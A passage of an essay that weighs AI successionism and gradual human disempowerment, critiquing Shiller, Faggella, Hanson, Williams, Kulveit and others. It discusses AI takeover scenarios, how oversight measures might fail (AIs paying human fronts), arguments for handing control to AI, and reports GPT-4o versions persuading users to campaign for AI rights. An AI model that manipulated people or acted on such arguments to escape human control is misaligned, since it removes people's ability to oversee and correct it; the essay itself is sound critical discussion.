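Musk testified on 28 April 2026 that Page called him a "specieist" in 2015 and that this was the reason OpenAI exists, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission and wanted more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, so it helped him to say that he had founded it to protect humanity. The date matters because an insult in 2015 would have come shortly before OpenAI's founding that December, while one in 2013 would have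 come more than two years earlier.

Page doesn't appear to have given his own account publicly. He probably did use the word "speciesist" or something close to it, but what he meant is much less clear. In some accounts he expects humans to merge with machines, and in Isaacson's he asks why a conscious machine would be worth less than a conscious person. That is a reasonable question, and someone can ask it without wanting humans to disappear.

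### What speciesism means

Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the term in 1970, in a leaflet against experiments on animals. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he compared speciesism to racism and sexism. Singer argues for giving equal weight to equal interests. In his view, if a pig and a person feel the same amount of pain, the pain is equally bad. This doesn't require treating them alike, because pigs lack some interests that people have, such as an interest in voting.

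Singer holds that only beings that can suffer or enjoy things have interests, so the charge of speciesism makes sense for AI only if AI systems can have experiences. Someone who doubts this because of how the systems work may be wrong about the facts but isn't speciesist. The mistake Singer describes would be to accept that an AI system suffers but say that this doesn't matter because it is made of silicon.

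AI minds could matter a great deal without humans having to yield to them. Citizens of a country can believe that foreigners' lives are worth as much as their own and still refuse to let another state annex them. Equal consideration would give AI systems a claim to decent treatment, and perhaps to some say in decisions that affect them, but it wouldn't automatically give them control over everyone else.

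In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone on Earth. The aliens are more advanced than humans and just as conscious. Alexander expects that even Page would side with humanity, and thinks calling this speciesist would be as strange as calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. One way to test for speciesism is to imagine that the newcomers are human, because if people would resist them just as hard, species isn't the reason they resist.

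Alexander's argument relies on rights to life, liberty and property, so it works best against a violent takeover. It is less useful if AI systems buy up the land at market prices, or if people gradually stop having children because they prefer artificial company. Those cases may not violate anyone's rights, so people who object need some other reason to want a human future.

### The case for a worthy successor

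Faggella and the philosopher Derek Shiller both offer successionist arguments that don't depend on inevitability. Faggella argues that if our distant ancestors, who were simple sea creatures, had been able to prevent anything cleverer from evolving, there would have been no music, science or friendship. He thinks most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered, and that it would be absurd to suppose value stops with us. He told the Journal, in a remark that Landymore reproduces, that the permanent home of all moral value will not be "opposable thumbs". He wants a successor that is conscious and can keep producing new kinds of experience.

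This is a good argument against the view that nothing better than humans could exist. But we approve of evolution's results partly because we are among them. Faggella measures value by "potentia", Spinoza's term for the powers by which a living thing keeps itself going. An extremely capable being could score highly on this and still be cruel. His own definition of a worthy successor also requires that you would *gladly* prefer it to humanity. By that standard, a successor that most people feared wouldn't yet be worthy, and refusing it would be reasonable.

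Shiller's "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017) makes a more careful case. He argues that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires only a comparatively small sacrifice from us. We may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits we choose, including traits that give them much better lives than ours. He concludes that, because the planet's resources are limited, we should arrange our own extinction and leave those resources to these beings. Nobody would have to be killed, because people could stop having children.

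Suppose the Earth can support ten billion people with lives worth 7 out of 10, or ten billion artificial beings with lives worth 9. Shiller's principle favours the artificial beings. But if they have no experiences, their lives are worth nothing. Replacement is therefore the better bet only if the chance that they are conscious is above 7/9, or about 78%. If their lives would be worth 70, any chance above 10% would be enough. The argument is strongest when the promised gains are enormous, which is also when people have the least experience to check them against. Since human extinction is permanent, it would make sense to wait for better evidence even if the odds looked good.

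The harm to people alive now may not be small either. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people do, from cancer research to raising children, would lose its point for them if they knew humanity was about to end. Some might find comfort in artificial heirs, but others wouldn't. Shiller's argument also depends on humans and artificial beings competing for the same resources. If there were room for both, creating happy artificial beings would be no reason to end humanity.

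### Which side are you on?

Shiller assumes that we should choose the future impartially, by asking which lives would be best. Bernard Williams rejected this assumption in "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006, after his death. Williams thought the universe has no point of view, so it can't rank humans above or below other beings. In his view, people care about other humans from a human point of view, the only one they have, and don't need to believe that humans matter to the cosmos. He also thought this concern differs from racism. Racists who have to defend themselves usually invent reasons, such as claims about intelligence, while people ordinarily accept "she's a human being" as a reason without further justification.

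Williams then imagined wise, fair and well-informed aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought that even if their reasoning was sound, the question left would be which side you are on, and a human who agreed to help them would have missed something.

Singer replied that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts, often to silence someone whose conscience is troubling them. This is a fair objection to using loyalty as an excuse for cruelty. If we learned that data centres were full of suffering minds, saying that we are on the human side wouldn't be enough. But loyalty can justify more modest things. A mother may save her own child from a fire before a stranger's, though she may not take the stranger's kidneys to keep her child healthy. Wanting humanity to continue seems closer to saving one's own child first, at least as long as it doesn't require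 mistreating anyone.

### May people protect their own line?

Laine, who distinguishes control successionism from experiential successionism, defends a right of this kind. Laine thinks people may protect themselves and their descendants, and may go on living and holding power, even if somebody "proved" that another arrangement was better. Laine also thinks they don't have to justify their goals in objective terms. Laine compares the successionist to someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that have more of whatever people say they like about forests. A person can refuse the offer without being able to define exactly what would be missing.

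Several readers were unconvinced. One said plastic is a poor example, because it's easy to imagine a better forest, with enormous trees, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes. The same reader would be delighted if such a forest existed somewhere, but wouldn't want it to replace every forest on earth. This is a reason to make room for new kinds of minds, but not to get rid of the old ones. Another reader felt no more attachment to humans 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AI systems, but feeling that way doesn't entitle anyone to give up other people's descendants.

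A harder objection is that anyone can claim Laine's right. AI companies could claim it for their businesses and refuse to listen to critics. AI systems could claim it over the whole universe and ignore human arguments about what is best. If everyone may pursue their own goals without justifying them, the most powerful will get their way, and they may well be AIs.

The right needs a limit. It should protect what people already have but not allow them to take what belongs to others. A company that put everyone's lives at risk would then be exceeding its rights, as would an AI system that seized the planet. Laine can no longer say that people need no general principle, because the limited right is one. Conscious AI systems, if people create them, could also claim some protection under it, including against being deleted for convenience.

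But AI systems that don't exist yet have nothing to defend. Shiller could reply that their good lives would still be lost if people refused to create them. Most people don't think a couple wrongs the children they might have had by deciding not to have any. If that's right, people don't wrong their potential AI successors by declining to build them.

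## Do these views concede the case for gradual disempowerment?

Land, Verdon and Sutton expect humans to lose control, and so do the researchers who warn about gradual disempowerment. Critics of successionism can take this to mean that the two camps agree about what will happen and differ only on whether it is bad. The argument has three steps:

1. The gradual disempowerment thesis joins a forecast to a verdict. The forecast is that competition will move power from people to AI, and the verdict is that this would be a catastrophe.
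2. Accelerationists and successionists accept the forecast, often more confidently than the researchers do.
3. So they dispute only the verdict.

If this is right, someone who likes e/acc because it promises growth and cheap energy is backing a movement whose founder expects humans to end up with little say.

Critics tend to imply this argument more than they state it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025, Rob Wiblin told David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, that some people found its scenarios unlikely, while others found them likely but not necessarily undesirable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, comes closer to stating the argument. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he notes that many people would prefer to pass control to AI, and he asks anyone with such a plan to "Speak Directly Into the Microphone". He seems to think that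 stating the plan openly would discredit it.

| | Losing control would be acceptable | Losing control would be unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans will lose control, at least by default** | Land, Verdon, Sutton; Faggella, if the successor is worthy | Kulveit, Duvenaud, Mowshowitz |
| **Humans will keep control, or no forecast** | Shiller (no forecast) | Andreessen |

Some of these placements are rough. Sutton says the change should be voluntary, so he may not accept every way of losing control. Andreessen is so sure people will stay in charge that he hardly discusses the alternative. Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize are not included because they forecast full automation, which isn't the same as loss of control.

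### Who accepts the forecast?

The charge fails against Andreessen and anyone else who expects AI to make individuals stronger. It also fails against the economist Tyler Cowen, who replied to the gradual disempowerment thesis in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). He called the thesis one of the smarter arguments he had seen but asked, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Cowen points out that one person already has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against him, yet societies rarely do this except to criminals. He doubts that AI systems in China and America would unite against people either, and he expects checks and balances to last.

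Mowshowitz answers that competition between firms is enough to bring about gradual disempowerment, even if AI systems never unite. He agrees that no single body was ever in charge, but says people's decisions still shaped what happened because every system needed their cooperation. He adds that checks and balances among humans have not kept monkeys safe. Cowen may well be right that power will stay spread out, but that helps people only if they hold some of it.

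Humans might keep economic power if they own the AI. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, AI systems that can't own property would leave all income to human owners of capital. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and people could tax the rest. Either arrangement would make a few people enormously powerful, but it wouldn't disempower everyone. The notes offer a guess that if developers solve alignment, universal disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

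Duvenaud replies that owning things may not be enough. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Few aristocrats starved, however, so his example is better evidence that human owners would lose their relative position than that they would be unable to feed themselves.

The charge works better against Land, Verdon and Sutton, though even they don't accept quite the same forecast. Kulveit and his co-authors think people will lose control unless they act to prevent it. They suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and building AI delegates to argue for people's interests. They admit that these measures don't amount to a plausible plan. Mowshowitz doubts that the measures would hold, since AI systems could pay people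 to act as fronts, and an overseer who kept slowing things down would soon lose their job. Still, people who know of no solution have reason to look for one, unlike people who are certain that none can exist.

The two camps also make the forecast for different reasons. Verdon relies on thermodynamics, and Sutton on the claim that the most intelligent beings end up with the power, which could happen through a sudden takeover. The concession clarifies what successionists have to defend, but it adds little evidence that the forecast is true, because agreement based on unreliable reasoning doesn't make a prediction more likely to be right.

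### Will people push back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual disempowerment is unlikely to happen as forecast. In Jedlička's reading, gradual scenarios are ones in which technology determines the course of history, people stay passive, and every feedback loop makes things worse. Jedlička expects some loops to work the other way. Workers who lose their jobs may organise, and people who feel that machines are crowding them may resist for that reason alone. The United States, China and the European Union also have such different institutions that they will probably adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely.

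The paper's examples include the Luddites, who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812; the later riots against threshing machines; and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. The screenwriters did win limits on how studios use AI, but they could strike only because the studios needed their scripts. If the thesis is right, people will lose this kind of leverage. Resistance is therefore more likely to work before AI can do most jobs than afterwards.

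Jedlička's argument is a problem for both camps, but a bigger one for the determinists. Kulveit and his co-authors can welcome the possibility of resistance, since they want people to resist, while Land and the Mechanize founders have to say that resistance will fail. Jedlička also mentions self-fulfilling prophecies, as when a bank collapses because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. Predictions of inevitable succession could work the same way if they persuade enough people that resistance is pointless.

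Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives, so people might keep control but live through years of unrest.

### What would competition select?

Critics have a stronger objection, which accepts the forecast. If competition decides what comes after us, nobody will have chosen the successor, and it may have nothing that successionists value. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the default is "locust-like beings" that want growth for its own sake, because competition rewards that. He expects sight, memory and communication to survive, since almost any agent can use them. But children's laughter, family farms and particular languages may disappear unless somebody protects them.

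Even a small disadvantage in copying can make a group of AI systems rare. Suppose half of all AI systems spend some of their resources on something worthwhile but unprofitable, such as music, and so make 2% fewer copies of themselves in each generation than the rest. They would be about 12% of the total after 100 generations and less than 2% after 200. Software can copy itself quickly, so 200 generations might not take long.

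This is a serious problem for Verdon, who wants consciousness to spread and merely assumes that unconscious machines would lose. It is also a problem for Faggella, who wants a worthy successor, because a process that rewards growth doesn't select for worthiness. It isn't a problem for Land, because his view never required the process to produce a particular outcome.

Siding with the AI systems wouldn't solve the problem. Wiblin suggested that someone might side with them because people may go on mistreating conscious machines forever, and an AI takeover would prevent that. Duvenaud answered that the AI systems would still be competing with one another. Human societies produced slavery, and a society of AI systems might too.

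The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) reviews a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone and probably wouldn't be happy afterwards. Hanson thinks joy is probably common among minds. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that developers are giving AI human traits such as laughter, friendship and a love of liberty, because we want it to live among us, and that AI systems will tend to pass these traits on.

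Hanson could be right, since nobody knows how common joy is among possible minds. But he expects AI to have human traits because it has to get along with humans, and that reason disappears if AI systems mostly deal with each other. Traits that began as a way of pleasing customers might last for a while, but competition would gradually remove any that put a system at a disadvantage.

Duvenaud also argues that we needn't worry about the case in which the successors turn out well, because then it doesn't matter what we do. This isn't quite right, because if the successors would be wonderful, delaying them would be a loss. But someone who can't tell whether they would turn out well still has good reason to find out first.

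### Every generation loses control

In his best-known reply, Hanson accepts that we will lose control but denies that this is unique to AI. He argues that every generation gives way to descendants whose values it would find strange. He thinks AI systems are "literally our descendants", because people now pass on most of what shapes their behaviour through culture, which AI inherits. In his 2025 review he says the usual case against AI proves too much, since it would apply to any descendants who changed enough and became powerful enough to hurt us.

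Hanson has long held something like this view. In a 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", he discussed the idea of making sure the first powerful AI has approved values and then stopping every other team. He called this "value totalitarianism" and was wary of the power it would require, though he admitted it was worth considering.

Hanson is right that our great-grandchildren may hold opinions that would horrify us, and few people think this entitles us to control them. But however odd their politics, human descendants will need food and breathable air, so they have strong reasons to keep the planet fit for people. AI systems may have no such reasons. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that anyone who treats AI as a special danger must believe that human descendants are far less likely to kill earlier generations than AI is, even if culture changes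 much faster. "Ask yourself how sure you are of that," he writes. Most people could be fairly sure, because children have rarely killed off their parents' generation, even though they have often rebelled against its values.

AI might also displace people who have decades left to live. Hanson doubts that clock time matters and would rather measure time by how much happens, but a 40-year-old who loses a livelihood to AI will still need a means of support for another 40 years.

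Hanson also appeals to evolution, which he says doesn't favour putting your own generation ahead of later ones. But people already do things that evolution doesn't favour, such as using contraception.

Duvenaud himself used to be less troubled by the distant future. When he considers that some other race might run the Earth in a thousand years, his first reaction is that he may not mind. Then he thinks of his children and their children, and asks on which day someone kills, starves or replaces them. Hanson could answer that nobody would have to do any of this if families gradually became more machine-like. That future would be much gentler, but competition doesn't guarantee it.

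A related argument is based on moral progress: if people a thousand years ago had fixed their values forever, we would think it a disaster, and our descendants might think the same if we fixed ours. Duvenaud called this an optical illusion. If we judge every age by how far its morals differ from ours, the past looks worse the further back we go, but the future will look worse too. Wiblin objected that morality might be more like science, with facts that people gradually discover. Duvenaud replied that even then we would need successors who care about those facts, and he doesn't expect competition to produce them.

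If Hanson is right that human values would drift anyway, it may be natural to worry about that drift too, as he does. According to Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, he warns that our civilisation is losing its ability to adapt and is likely to collapse and give way to a more adaptive successor.

### Handing over on purpose

People could also deliberately give up control to AI that shares their goals. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the thesis treats handing decisions to AI as a loss in itself. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI might make much better decisions for them. It compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and says that refusing to hand over control "could be a grave mistake".

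This is a good point, and Duvenaud accepts much of it. He expects that even in a good future AI would make most decisions, provided that people would approve on reflection if the AI asked them how it was doing. We let surgeons and pilots make decisions for us without feeling that we have lost control of our lives, but we can change surgeons. If people could no longer take control back from AI, their approval would matter less, because withdrawing it would have no effect.

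Mowshowitz separates two stages. People first have to make AI do what its users want. They then have to keep control while AI outperforms them at nearly everything, or plan a future without control that is still good for them. He grants that succession "doesn't automatically have to mean doom", but thinks a good outcome would be very hard to arrange and that the odds look especially bad if people lose control by accident. He has yet to see a succession proposal that he thinks has much chance of avoiding human extinction. These are judgements he hasn't proved, but an unplanned handover does leave fewer chances to correct mistakes.

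Faggella and Shiller want a successor with particular qualities, which somebody would have to design and check. An unplanned race could use up the resources that successor needs or produce a rival that destroys it. They therefore have a reason to help Kulveit prevent gradual disempowerment, even though they disagree with him about what should eventually follow.

### Why does successionism spread?

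Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025) examines why people find successionism attractive, leaving aside whether it is true. He starts from the discomfort of building AI. Many developers know the arguments that AI could be disastrous but keep building it, and almost nobody wants to be the villain. They may also feel sad that machines will outdo them, or afraid of ending up on the wrong side of history. Successionism relieves all of this by letting developers believe that they are heroes, that history is with them and that the future will be good.

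Such a belief can arise without anyone designing it. People try out many combinations of old ideas, such as guilt about how humans treat animals or the thought that AI systems are our children, and the combinations that make them feel better spread. Kulveit adds that AI systems can now spread these ideas too, since chatbots that claim to be conscious may win sympathy and attention.

He expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to AI development. The guest list at Faggella's symposium fits this, but it would also fit if people who already liked the idea had gone to work in AI. Discomfort can't be the whole explanation, because developers can also relieve it by telling themselves that the risk is small, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. Kulveit says these excuses are more common.

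If successionism spreads, it could help bring about the disempowerment it welcomes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a possible future in which people gain an advantage over one another by giving AI more freedom, and then adopt successionism to justify it. Each of them gets a larger share of the control humans still have, while humanity's total control shrinks. Duvenaud similarly imagines institutions that dismiss people's claims on land and energy as speciesist, because the same resources could support millions of more sympathetic digital minds.

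Still, a belief can be both comforting and true, such as the belief that flying is safer than driving. Critics could also explain fear of AI the way Kulveit explains successionism, since it may be exciting to think you know a terrible secret that others have missed. His account gives people a reason to check their motives, but it doesn't answer the arguments for successionism.

Kulveit offers some arguments against successionism in an appendix. One concerns legitimacy. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would probably have to use force or trickery to get their way. This argument is persuasive against a small group that imposes its choice on everyone else, but less so if people freely choose to have fewer children. A free choice may be hard to recognise, though, once AI becomes very persuasive. Kulveit points out that some versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI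 model from 2024, had already talked users into campaigning for AI rights.

He also says that extinction would betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here. This argument is weaker, because many of those ancestors hoped we would keep their religion, and few of us feel bound by that hope.

His argument from irreversibility is better. We understand consciousness and value poorly, so replacing humanity might destroy something important before anyone knew what it was, and nobody could bring it back. He thinks people should become wiser, individually and together, before deciding on any handover. Waiting would mean losing the lives that the Mechanize founders point to, but humanity could still decide to hand over later.
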